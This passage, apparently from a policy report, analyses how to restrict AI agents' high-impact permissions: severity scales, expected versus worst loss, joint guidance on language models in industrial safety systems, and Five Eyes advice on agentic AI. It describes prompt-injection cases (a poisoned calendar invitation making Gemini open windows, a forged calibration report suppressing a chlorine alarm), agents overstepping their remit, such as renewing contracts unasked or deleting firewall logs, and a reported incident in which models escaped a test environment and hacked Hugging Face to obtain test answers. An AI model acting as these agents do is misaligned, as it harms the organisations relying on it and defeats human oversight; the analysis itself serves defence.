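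The test catches one danger that both combination rules miss. The read-only summariser can't pay anyone, but hidden text in an email could insert a false claim into its summary that the timber yard has changed banks. If the clerk relies on that summary to pay £4,200, the model's output is the basis for the payment. Meta mentions misinformation in an agent's response only as a lower-consequence outcome that its rule doesn't cover. A similar summary about a patient's allergies would clearly meet OMB's definition.

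It can also miss dangers that the combination rules catch, because it is based on the job the agency has given the model. An assistant that summarises an office's email isn't normally the basis for any significant decision, but if it has the same flaw as Copilot, a stranger can use it to steal the office's files. The NCSC's worst-case rule would catch this because it is based on what a criminal could do with the model's tools.

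### Scales of severity

Security researchers have begun to grade agents' actions by severity, partly because the attack success rate counts every successful attack the same. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 6. At levels 0 and 1 the agent does no harm, either because it attempted no harmful action or a control blocked the action. Level 2 is a reversible action that affects only the user, and level 3 is an irreversible one. At level 4 the effect reaches another person, an outside address or a shared resource. At level 5 the agent expands someone's access, and at level 6 it carries out a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

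The grades captured harm that the success rate missed. A defence that marked outside text reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small older model, from 48% to 40%, but the number of test runs that reached level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. In another test, a defence removed the email tool and the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. In one run, however, the agent passed the information on by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. These numbers are very small, and the other three models in the study took no harmful actions, so the results don't show how often this happens. But they are a good reason for a buyer to ask what the remaining successful attacks did.

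The scale ignores how much harm an action does. Sending £380 to a thief and sending £380,000 are both level 4. Permanently deleting the only copy of a user's doctoral thesis is level 3, below sharing something as harmless as a departmental lunch menu with a stranger. Owiredu-Ashley's order makes sense for an administrator who worries most about attackers spreading through a network, but the doctoral student would reasonably rank the deletion higher.

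*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, scores such properties separately. Harm intensity measures how bad the direct effect is, which for a payment means the amount. Scale is the number of people, files or services the action touches. Other scores cover how vulnerable the affected people are, how many other systems depend on the component, and how far the victim can recover. Separate scores avoid automatically ranking the thesis below the menu, but someone still has to decide how much each score should count.

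An average is a poor way to do that. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives physical agents, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, a score of 3 for autonomy, authority to act, reach of harm and reversibility, but lower scores on the other dimensions bring their average down to 1.92. The framework still places them in its high-risk tier, which is right because low scores on unrelated dimensions don't make a surgical robot that can make an irreversible cut any safer.

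A different problem is that absolute amounts don't account for a company's size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale for harm to society. Its third level, "substantial", starts at one death or $1 million in losses. That is sensible for comparing national risks, but a small building company could go bankrupt from a much smaller loss, so a company needs to measure losses against what it can survive.

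Professionals can disagree about how severe a flaw is even when they have an established scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5 ("high"). A policy that forbade only critical risks would have covered EchoLeak under Microsoft's score but not under the database's.

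There is little sign that models become more careful as the stakes rise. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) sorts injected requests into three tiers and reports averages over 16 models. The agents obeyed requests for reversible changes in 16.4% of runs, requests to send or delete something in 9.2%, and requests for money or credentials in 12.2%. The requests also differed in other ways, so the small gaps between these rates may mean nothing. Still, a company shouldn't count on the model to recognise a high-impact action and stop, so ordinary software has to hold the list of such actions and block them.

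### Expected loss and worst loss

Suppose two building companies use the accounts assistant. The first company's bank refuses any payment above $500 and lets the company recall a payment within 24 hours. The second company's bank allows payments of up to $500,000 and doesn't allow recalls. As before, each company should expect two of the year's 200 malicious emails to work. Every thief asks for the maximum in a single payment.

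The first company's clerk looks through the payments every afternoon and recalls 80% of the false ones in time, so the company's expected loss is 2 × $500 × 0.2 = $200 a year. The second company's is 2 × $500,000 = $1 million. So far, any sensible test would rank the first company's arrangement above the second's.

Now suppose the second company buys better protection, and its supplier claims that a malicious email has a one-in-a-million chance of working. At that rate, the expected loss falls to 200 × 0.000001 × $500,000 = $100 a year.

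| | $500 limit, 24-hour recall | $500,000 limit, no recall, better protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one malicious email works | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Expected loss a year | $200 | $100 |
| Worst loss from one payment | $500 | $500,000 |

A rule against uses with an expected loss above $150 a year would reject the $500 assistant and accept the $500,000 one. A rule against uses that could lose more than $10,000 in one payment would do the opposite.

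One advantage of expected loss is that it reflects the first company's recall arrangement, which cuts the figure from $1,000 a year to $200. The worst loss stays at $500 with or without a recall, because in the worst case the clerk misses the payment. Expected loss also suits an organisation that bears thousands of separate small risks, since its actual losses will be close to the average.

But the second company has only one bank account, so it will never lose the average of $100 in a year. It will lose nothing in almost every year, and a single $500,000 loss may put it out of business.

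The larger problem is the one-in-a-million figure, because a tester would need about three million attempts without a single success to be 95% confident of it, and those attempts would have to be as good as the real attacker's. Willison describes a 2025 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against PIGuard, the filter that did well on the standard attack in *AutoDojo*, rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 71% with automated adaptive ones.

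If the true chance is one in 10,000, the second company's expected loss is $10,000 a year, a hundred times the estimate, but its worst loss is still $500,000. The worst loss is therefore the better test for a permission that could ruin the company. Expected loss is useful for choosing between arrangements whose worst case the company could survive.

### Small permissions that add up

The first company's loss is limited to $500 only if the assistant makes just one false payment. Nothing described so far stops one malicious email from requesting 1,000 payments of $500, for a total of $500,000. At ten payments a minute, the assistant would finish in an hour and forty minutes. The recall would save the money if the clerk noticed within a day, but a thief could send the email on a Friday evening, when the clerk might not notice until Monday.

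The first company should have measured what OpenAI calls an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Here, that is everything the assistant can pay between Friday evening and Monday afternoon, when the clerk next looks. A cap on total payments would reduce that amount, as it would with the earlier limit of £500 per email.

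Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be high-impact in combination. Suppose the assistant can update suppliers' contact details, pay approved suppliers and archive old emails. A reviewer might readily approve each of these. An attacker who controls the assistant can replace the timber yard's bank details, wait for the assistant to pay a genuine £4,200 invoice, and archive the yard's reminders when the money doesn't arrive. The payment would look legitimate because it is for the right amount and is recorded under an approved supplier's name.

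Such a combination can go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and renews it so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price within the limit, but the agent has signed a contract that nobody asked for.

A review of individual actions tends to miss these chains. Owiredu-Ashley asked three advanced models to grade records of agents' actions. The models' grades closely matched the scoring software's overall, but every time an agent had sent data out and then deleted the original, all three graded only the sending. A human reviewer who fills out a separate form for each permission could easily make the same mistake.

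Permissions can also add up across many agents. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. They propose a written profile of what each agent may do, but point out that one overly broad credential template would affect every agent made from it without appearing in any agent's profile. They therefore also propose a profile for the platform itself that limits what any agent built there can do. Software has to enforce that limit, and if one agent exceeds it, the profiles of all the others become void.

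## The joint guidance on language models in industrial control systems

At a waterworks, a high-impact permission may let a language model control a chlorine pump. Too much chlorine can injure people, and too little can leave bacteria in the water. Operators can't correct the dose once people have drunk the water.

On 3 December 2025, five days before David C's post appeared, nine agencies from seven countries published advice for plants like this, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with seven partners, including the NSA, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the NCSC. Companies such as BP, Cisco and the security firm Darktrace contributed. Most of the text explains how the owners of critical infrastructure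 can introduce AI safely, but one sentence in a table advises against a particular use.

### Functional safety and the Purdue model

In the guidance, "safety" always means functional safety, the part of a plant's physical safety that depends on equipment working correctly. For example, a waterworks might have a controller that continuously adjusts the chlorine pump to keep the chlorine in the water at a target concentration. A separate device also measures the chlorine and cuts power to the pump if the concentration passes a fixed limit. The controller runs the process, while the cut-off device performs a safety function and may go years without being triggered.

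Security means protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, changes and disruption, so a plant can be secure and still unsafe. In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley, the head of information security at Noma Security, gives the example of a language model at a water treatment plant that misreads unusual sensor values and whose recommendation changes the chemical dose, although no attacker has got in.

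Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the machinery up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it to show where AI typically fits.

| Level | Equipment | At the waterworks | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move something | Chlorine sensor, pump motor | Data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller that sets the pump's speed | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep equipment in a known safe state |
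| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screen for chlorination | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Server that stores years of readings | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, purchasing, work orders | Language models and agents for business processes, and analysis of plant data |

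The predictive models at levels 0 to 3 usually take in numbers and return a number or a category, such as the chance that a pump will fail within a month. An attacker can falsify the numbers but can't give such a model written instructions, because it doesn't process language. A language model reads procedures, emails and reports, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

The agencies say only that companies "typically" use language models at levels 4 and 5, so Kelley goes further than they do in calling the table a map of where AI "belongs". The entry for level 3 includes AI models, of an unspecified kind, that make recommendations to operators. A company that used a language model to advise operators in its control room would therefore be doing something unusual, but it wouldn't be going against the guidance.

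### The sentence on safety decisions

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". This restriction appears in the reliability row of a table of risks. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate, which means making up a plausible but false answer.

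The guidance lists prompt injection in a different row, on cybersecurity, as an example of a risk specific to AI. For that row, the agencies recommend secure development, careful integration and thorough testing. An operator could do all of this without giving up any use of a language model.

Commentators also understood the sentence to be about reliability. Kelley linked it to hallucinations and to the way a model can respond differently to the same input. Marcus Fowler, chief executive of Darktrace Federal, attributed it to "unpredictability and limited explainability" in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. Kelley's article is a good reason to check the original guidance before citing it, because one of her sentences omits the word "not" and so makes the agencies appear to recommend language models for safety decisions. She quotes them correctly in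 the next paragraph.

Anyone who cites the sentence as advice on prompt injection is therefore giving the agencies a reason they didn't give. This matters because the two reasons support different restrictions:

- A model that reads only sensor values and the waterworks' own procedures has little exposure to prompt injection. The sentence still rules it out as a replacement for the chlorine cut-off, because it can hallucinate.
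- A model that reads contractors' emails and orders spare parts makes no safety decisions, so the sentence doesn't apply to it. An attacker could still use it to steal the plant's network diagrams, which the agencies describe as highly valuable to adversaries.
- If a developer could one day show that a model hallucinated less often than engineers make mistakes, the agencies' stated reason would lose most of its force. An objection based on prompt injection would not.

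Prompt injection strengthens the case against using language models for safety decisions if untrusted content can reach the model. An attacker can time an injection to coincide with an emergency, such as a chlorine leak, and write something that sounds right. Hallucinations happen by accident, so they are no more likely during a leak than at any other time, unless the leak itself confuses the model, and an experienced operator may notice that something is odd. Even a plant without an internet connection may have plenty of untrusted text, including contractors' reports, suppliers' manuals, and shift logs that quote them.

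The sentence is also vague. "Almost certainly" leaves room for exceptions, but the agencies don't name any. They define "safety" in an appendix, but not "safety decision". It's also unclear how much "AI such as LLMs" covers. The agencies can't have meant all AI, since they list predictive models that help keep equipment in a safe state. According to the disclaimer, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary."

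### Failure rates and attackers

Engineers already specify how reliable a safety function must be using the four safety integrity levels (SILs) defined in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. The level depends on the chance that the function fails when needed if the plant needs it no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often or works continuously.

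| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, the first column means that SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands and SIL 4 allows at most one in 10,000.

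The waterworks can use these figures to choose its chlorine cut-off. Its engineers expect the controller to overdose the water once every 10 years, and the company has decided to tolerate a dangerous overdose reaching homes once every 5,000 years. The cut-off must therefore fail in no more than 0.2% of overdoses (10 ÷ 5,000), which is within SIL 2.

Suppose the company replaces the cut-off with a language model that reads the sensor values and maintenance files and decides whether to stop the pump. In 10,000 simulated overdoses, the model fails to stop the pump 20 times. Its failure rate is also one in 500, so the model seems as good as the device it replaced.

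An attacker then adds a sentence to a contractor's calibration report, claiming that the chlorine sensor reads high and that staff should ignore its alarm until Friday. If the wording works, the model may fail every time the report is in its prompt. The failure rate of one in 500 came from simulations of ordinary overdoses, none of which included that report.

The calculation also assumes that an overdose and a failure of the cut-off happen together only by chance. An attacker who can also tamper with the dose will wait to do so until the report is in the files. A second model may not help much. Two independent devices that each fail once in 100 overdoses should both fail about once in 10,000, but two copies of the same model reading the same report will probably fail together.

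Forged reasoning fooled the models in Ye and colleagues' tests more than half the time, and a safety device that failed that often would miss even SIL 1 by a wide margin. A better attacker might succeed even more often. By contrast, an engineer can measure how often a valve sticks and expect roughly the same rate next year, because no attacker is trying to make it stick.

IEC 61508 uses failure rates, but it also requires a disciplined process for designing and checking software, because software doesn't wear out like a valve. Language models also fit this requirement badly, because nobody can inspect one line by line to confirm that it will always stop the pump. According to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI in 2022. The IET, a British engineering institution,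 has since published guidance on making the safety case for AI in safety functions.

International standards bodies have also begun to supply the missing guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers using AI inside a safety function, using AI to design one, and using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. Work on further guidance started in February 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

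Conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment is the most promising of these arrangements for a language model. At the waterworks, a model could adjust the pump while the old cut-off enforced the limit, so a prompt injection could raise the chlorine only as far as that limit. The plant would also need a minimum limit, or an attacker could make the model stop adding chlorine. The model must also be unable to change either limit, since the agencies warn that attackers can manipulate AI to bypass safety measures.

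### From a calendar invitation to a window

Researchers have already used text to make a language model operate physical devices, though in homes rather than industrial systems. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistant that didn't require access to the devices. The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the invitation, and the instructions could make it operate devices in the user's home, for example to open the windows.

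The attack worked only if the user's settings let the invitation reach the calendar and the user asked the assistant about meetings or emails. But the attacker could easily send the invitation to many more people.

In Purdue model terms, the assistant connected a level 5 calendar to a level 0 window motor. A well-designed plant has controllers, network barriers and safety functions between those levels, so the same invitation would be unlikely to open a valve at the waterworks. But the company could undo much of that protection by giving one assistant access to both the office calendar and the controllers.

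### What the guidance allows

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. The NSA (2025) summarised this as advice to use AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

The agencies' invented example of a suitable project is a system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance and is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk they list is that a wrong prediction could lead someone to replace equipment too early. That is a mild worst case, as long as staff keep inspecting the generators the system doesn't flag.

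The guidance also allows AI outside the plant to analyse its data. The agencies prefer that the plant's own network push the data out, so that the AI system has no standing access to it. The waterworks could send its readings to an office server every ten minutes, and a language model there could write the morning report. A prompt injection in an office email might corrupt the report or leak the readings, but it couldn't change the speed of the pump, because the network would block the model from reaching the plant however the model behaved.

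The one-way connection doesn't protect the plant if a person acts on the model's output. An engineer might read in the morning report that the chlorine target is too low and enter the figure it recommends. For AI that only advises, the agencies therefore suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing approval process for changes. They also recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

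The agencies also allow direct control by AI, but they say to "limit" it when no person is involved and to use caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or other triggers that bring in a person. The system should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

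At the waterworks, AI could adjust the chlorine dose within a narrow range. If a second sensor disagreed with the first, ordinary software would return control of the pump to the old controller and alert the operator. The company would have to keep the old controller working, and the operator would need enough practice to take over. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run a plant without it.

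An operator can impose these limits only on AI it knows about. The agencies therefore want buyers to ask suppliers which AI features a product contains, where the models run, and whether the plant can turn the features off.

### When advice becomes the decision

At three in the morning, a brief power cut at the waterworks sets off 300 alarms in two minutes. A language model ranks them for the only operator on duty. The model's files include the calibration report with the attacker's sentence about the chlorine sensor, so the model ranks the chlorine alarm 40th. The operator starts with the top five, which are all genuine, and reaches the chlorine alarm 50 minutes later.

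Formally, the model only gave advice and the operator made every decision, but the operator ignored the chlorine for 50 minutes because of the ranking.

Suppliers already offer products for this situation. Emerson (2026), an American automation company, announced an agent for power and water plants that prioritises and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive at once. The company says that "every recommendation flows through human operators who retain full control".

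An operator may have little control during an alarm flood. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Colin Hams, a product manager at the control-system maker Honeywell, said that operators can actively monitor only three to five items during an abnormal event. An operator with that limit can check the alarms at the top of the list, but not whether the other 295 are in the right order.

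OPM's test of independent review, written for federal hiring, is also useful for plants, where the question is whether the operator had the time and information to reach a different conclusion without the model. An engineer reading the morning report usually does, because the original readings are available and nothing has to happen that minute, but the operator at three in the morning doesn't. In that case, ranking the chlorine alarm is in practice a safety decision, and the agencies' sentence should apply to it.

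The waterworks could test this in a simulator by inserting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the operators reject. If the operators accept nearly all of them, their approval adds little protection.

New operators probably benefit most from advice and are the least likely to notice when it is wrong. Hams said about 40% of the industrial workforce is expected to retire within a decade, and Honeywell promotes its software partly as a way for newer operators to run a plant with a veteran's knowledge.

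The waterworks can keep some of the ranking. Ordinary software could keep a fixed list of safety alarms and always show them first, in a part of the screen the model can't change, while the model ranks the rest. If the company has kept its separate chlorine cut-off, the pump will have stopped before the operator reads any alarms.

### Language models in control-system products

When the agencies published their guidance, few plants used AI of any kind. In December 2025, Professional Security reported a comment that adoption in industry was limited, with some organisations piloting language model assistants for engineering and operations. Over the following year, the largest suppliers of control systems announced or began selling products that use language models.

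Some of these products advise operators. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant uses language models to analyse a site's data in real time and warn operators of problems. Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in November 2025, and Chevron also tried the product. In the pilots, its predictions came an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm would have sounded. Honeywell (2026) put it on sale in March 2026.

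Five minutes is useful if the warning is right, but an operator who has seen many false warnings may well ignore the next one. Honeywell doesn't say in its announcement how often the assistant warned of problems that never came. The agencies advise operators to find this out and to compare the number of false warnings with the number of real ones.

In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced its next product, Experion Cognition, as a platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf. The company demonstrated it at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi run by Borouge International and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of 2026.

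The language model has a smaller role here than the announcement suggests, though the product sounds like what the agencies advised against. According to Control Global, a small language model turns a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions. The plant's experts check every instruction before operators can use it. Hams said the system doesn't generate instructions while the plant is running, because AI can be "flawed and hallucinating problems". The platform runs on the plant's own hardware without an internet connection, normally at level 3 but optionally at level 2.

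The design deals with hallucination, the agencies' stated concern, and should also make prompt injection harder. An expert with time to read one procedure carefully would have to miss the attacker's sentence. That could still happen if the attacker had altered the procedure itself, since the automated version would match the written one. The plant therefore has to control who can edit its procedures.

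Experion Cognition can also take some actions automatically, such as replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Honeywell says the system keeps every critical safeguard in place. A plant's safety functions should still read their own sensors directly. If the chlorine cut-off at the waterworks relied on the calculated value, it could miss a real overdose that the software had misclassified as a sensor fault. That danger exists whether or not the software uses a language model.

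Emerson still required a person's approval before its agents could act. Its first five agents for power and water plants were due in autumn 2026, and it planned another 28. One diagnoses stalled start-up sequences in steam turbines and recommends a correction, which Emerson says takes seconds instead of hours. The operator can usually check the recommendation against the turbine's readings, and a stalled start-up is less urgent than a flood of alarms.

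Other products help engineers write the software that controls a plant. Rockwell Automation (2026) announced FactoryTalk Conductor in October and plans to start selling it in early 2027. Engineers describe a task in ordinary language, and the platform coordinates AI agents and the company's tools for designing, simulating and testing control systems. Customers can choose which language models to connect.

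Such a model may never connect to a running plant, but a program it helps to write can end up in a level 1 controller. The model's own Purdue level is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do. Simulation should catch a program that overdoses the water every day, but it is less likely to catch one that an attacker designed to overdose it only when two rare conditions occur together. So an engineer still has to read the code.

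Most of the remaining products are closer to the uses that the agencies expected at levels 4 and 5. In December, Emerson (2026) announced language model agents for simulating chemical processes and planning refinery production. Siemens (2026) sells software that connects AI agents to data from plants and offices. Vivix, a Brazilian glassmaker, has used it with Anthropic's Claude to build what it calls a Virtual Engineer. Siemens also lets customers connect AI models directly to its controllers for tasks such as controlling motion, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* (2026), which doesn't call them language models.

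It's hard to tell how many plants follow the guidance. Rockwell Automation's own survey found that a third of manufacturing operations are "AI-augmented", but that could include the predictive models that plants have used for years. Almost all the evidence about language models comes from companies that sell them. Honeywell and Emerson report quicker diagnoses and earlier warnings in their announcements, but no results from prompt injection tests. Both use human approval and expert checks, which is broadly in line with the agencies' advice, but they would have good commercial reasons to do so anyway, since few refineries would buy a control system that behaves unpredictably.

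Later advice from agencies in five of the seven countries covers AI agents in general and recommends using them only for low-risk tasks. That would arguably rule out an agent that runs a chlorine pump, even if an operator approves every change.

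## The Five Eyes advice to keep AI agents to low-risk tasks

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide for governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies are from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Most of the guide describes security measures for people who build or run AI agents, but its introduction contains two restrictions.

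One recommendation from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is never to grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". Their examples of overly broad access are fairly ordinary: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An organisation can keep such an agent and still comply if it reduces the agent's permissions. The NCSC's summary, in New Business, left out the word "broad", so it arguably allows the calendar bot.

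The other restriction is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The building company's accounts assistant might meet the restriction on access but not this one, so the company would probably have to remove the assistant's payment tool.

Prompt injection is only one of the agencies' reasons for this advice. They give the example of a phishing email that gets an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. They also worry about agents that go wrong without an attacker, such as one that has to keep a system running and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A reliable defence against prompt injection would therefore weaken the case for the restrictions but not eliminate it.

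### The procurement agent

The guide's scenario about a procurement agent shows how a company can lose control of an agent gradually:

1. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to vendors on its own. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews the agent's permissions once, when it deploys the agent.
3. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust whatever it does.
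4. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the use of the agent's privileges.
5. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do. No alert goes off.
6. The audit logs show a trusted agent at work, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. To address these, they recommend elsewhere in the guide that the organisation check the agent's authority at every request, issue credentials that expire after each job, and have a person approve high-impact actions.

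These are all mitigations, and the agent would still handle procurement with them in place. Restricting agents to low-risk tasks would have prevented the attack at step 1, because an agent that approves payments on its own isn't doing low-risk work. The agencies don't draw this conclusion from their own example.

The Five Eyes agencies call the compromised tool "low-risk", but its risk depends on the agent it is connected to. Suppose the tool only looks up delivery dates. By itself, it can do nothing worse than return a wrong date. It becomes dangerous when the organisation connects it to an agent that can make payments, because an attacker who controls the tool can use its output for prompt injection. The risk of a task also depends on what else the agent can do.

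### What counts as low-risk

The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". They mention low-risk tasks together with repetitive and well-defined ones. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't set a threshold. Their examples of actions where an error would have serious consequences are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

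Two of their other scenarios involve work that a manager could in good faith have approved as low-risk. In one, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, gets the agent to use sensitive account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

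In the other scenario, an agent installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install one and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider isn't in the IT group. In both cases, a reviewer who read only the task description would have missed the danger.

"Non-sensitive" could exclude even more than "low-risk". Sorting invoices into folders is among the safest tasks an agent can do, but the invoices contain suppliers' prices and bank details. The agencies write that agents often hold a lot of sensitive information, including users' prompts, internal documents and keys to other services. If handling any of this makes a task sensitive, the advice would rule out most useful agents.

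The advice also leaves unclear whether agencies are judging a task's risk before or after protections. Suppose the building company's bank caps the assistant's payments at £500 a month. If the agencies mean the risk after protections, the company could argue that paying invoices is now a low-risk task. A company with a less reliable protection, such as an email filter, could argue the same, and the restriction would then rule out very little. If they mean the risk before protections, no cap could make payments acceptable. A sensible compromise would count only protections that reduce the worst case, such as the bank's cap, and ignore filters and model training.

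The restriction also removes much of the reason to use an agent. According to the agencies, agents can pursue underspecified objectives and make long-term plans, unlike other systems built on language models. A repetitive, well-defined task requires neither ability, and ordinary software can often do it. The agencies also advise organisations to consider such alternatives, so an organisation that follows all their advice may have few tasks left for an agent.

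### Controls for high-stakes actions

The agencies' introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but they also explain how to control agents that do riskier things. They recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve any with high stakes. They also tell organisations to put "high-risk agents" in separate domains, though an organisation that had followed the introduction wouldn't have any.

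They also recommend deploying agents in phases with "progressively increasing access and autonomy". The organisation should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its scope.

Some of this is compatible with the restriction, because an agent with a low-risk task may still attempt a high-stakes action. An agent that sorts invoices might classify a folder as a duplicate and try to delete it. The agencies want controls to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities". Requiring a clerk to approve deletions would be one such control.

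An agent can also gain autonomy without taking on a riskier task. It could first suggest a folder for each invoice, then file the invoices while a clerk checks them, and finally file them by itself.

But this doesn't explain the advice on high-risk agents. The agencies may have included it for organisations that already use them. They begin the guide by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Giving one rule to organisations still choosing their first agent and a set of controls to those already using high-risk agents would make sense, but the agencies should have said which advice was for whom.

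### "Only" and "begin with"

The agencies have also worded the restriction differently across their publications. CISA (2026) announced the guide in an alert to subscribers and in a press release, which HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reproduced. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published a summary on the day of the release. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice in July after a security incident at OpenAI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the Canadian edition of the guide.

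| Publication in 2026 | Advice on which tasks to give agents |
|---|---|
| Joint guide, introduction (1 May) | "Only" low-risk and non-sensitive tasks |
| Joint guide, conclusion | Deploy incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks |
| NSA press release (30 April) | Deploy incrementally, with no mention of low-risk tasks |
| CISA alert (1 May) | No mention of low-risk tasks |
| CISA press release, in HSToday | "Begin with" low-risk and non-sensitive uses |
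| Australian Signals Directorate summary (1 May) | Deploy incrementally and limit agents to low-risk tasks |
| NCSC post, in New Business (May) | Only low-risk tasks, but also build confidence in pilots before expanding the scope |
| Australian Signals Directorate notice (24 July) | Begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope" |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security edition (21 July, modified 10 September) | "Only" low-risk and non-sensitive tasks |

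Suppose the building company's agent has sorted invoices for three months without an error. If the restriction is a standing limit, the agent should keep to sorting invoices. If it is a first stage, the company can start to consider letting the agent pay them.

The word "only" is the best evidence that the restriction is a standing limit, and the Canadian edition strengthens that evidence. The sentence just before the restriction originally advised adopting agents "with security in mind", but the Canadian edition advises adopting them "cautiously by carefully assessing" their use. Someone therefore revised this passage and left "only" in place, though the Canadian agency may not have felt free to change a joint recommendation by itself.

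There is more evidence that the limit to low-risk tasks is a first stage. It includes the guide's conclusion, its advice on phased deployment, CISA's press release and the NCSC's advice to expand after a pilot. According to DIGIT, the NCSC also acknowledged in its interim advice of August that organisations may give some agents access to live systems and let them make decisions with little or no human intervention.

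The Australian notice of 24 July is particularly good evidence because the directorate published it after an alarming incident. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the solution to the test. This would have been a good time to stress a standing limit, but the directorate encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI and to increase agents' autonomy as their confidence and safeguards matured.

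Businesses have mostly heard the milder version of the advice. MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption* described low-risk uses as the starting point. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*, an article for small Australian firms, summed up the advice as "start small, and widen access only as trust builds".

The agencies probably did mean low-risk tasks to be a first stage. For now, though, the two readings should lead to much the same decisions. The agencies want organisations to use evaluations to decide when to expand an agent's scope, but they also write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. An organisation therefore has no dependable way to tell when the first stage is over.

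A successful pilot doesn't solve this problem. A thief has little reason to attack an agent that can only sort invoices, so after three months without incident, the building company still knows little about what would happen once the agent could make payments. The agencies could have avoided the confusion by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks until evaluation methods improve.

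### A gym booking and the advice to individuals

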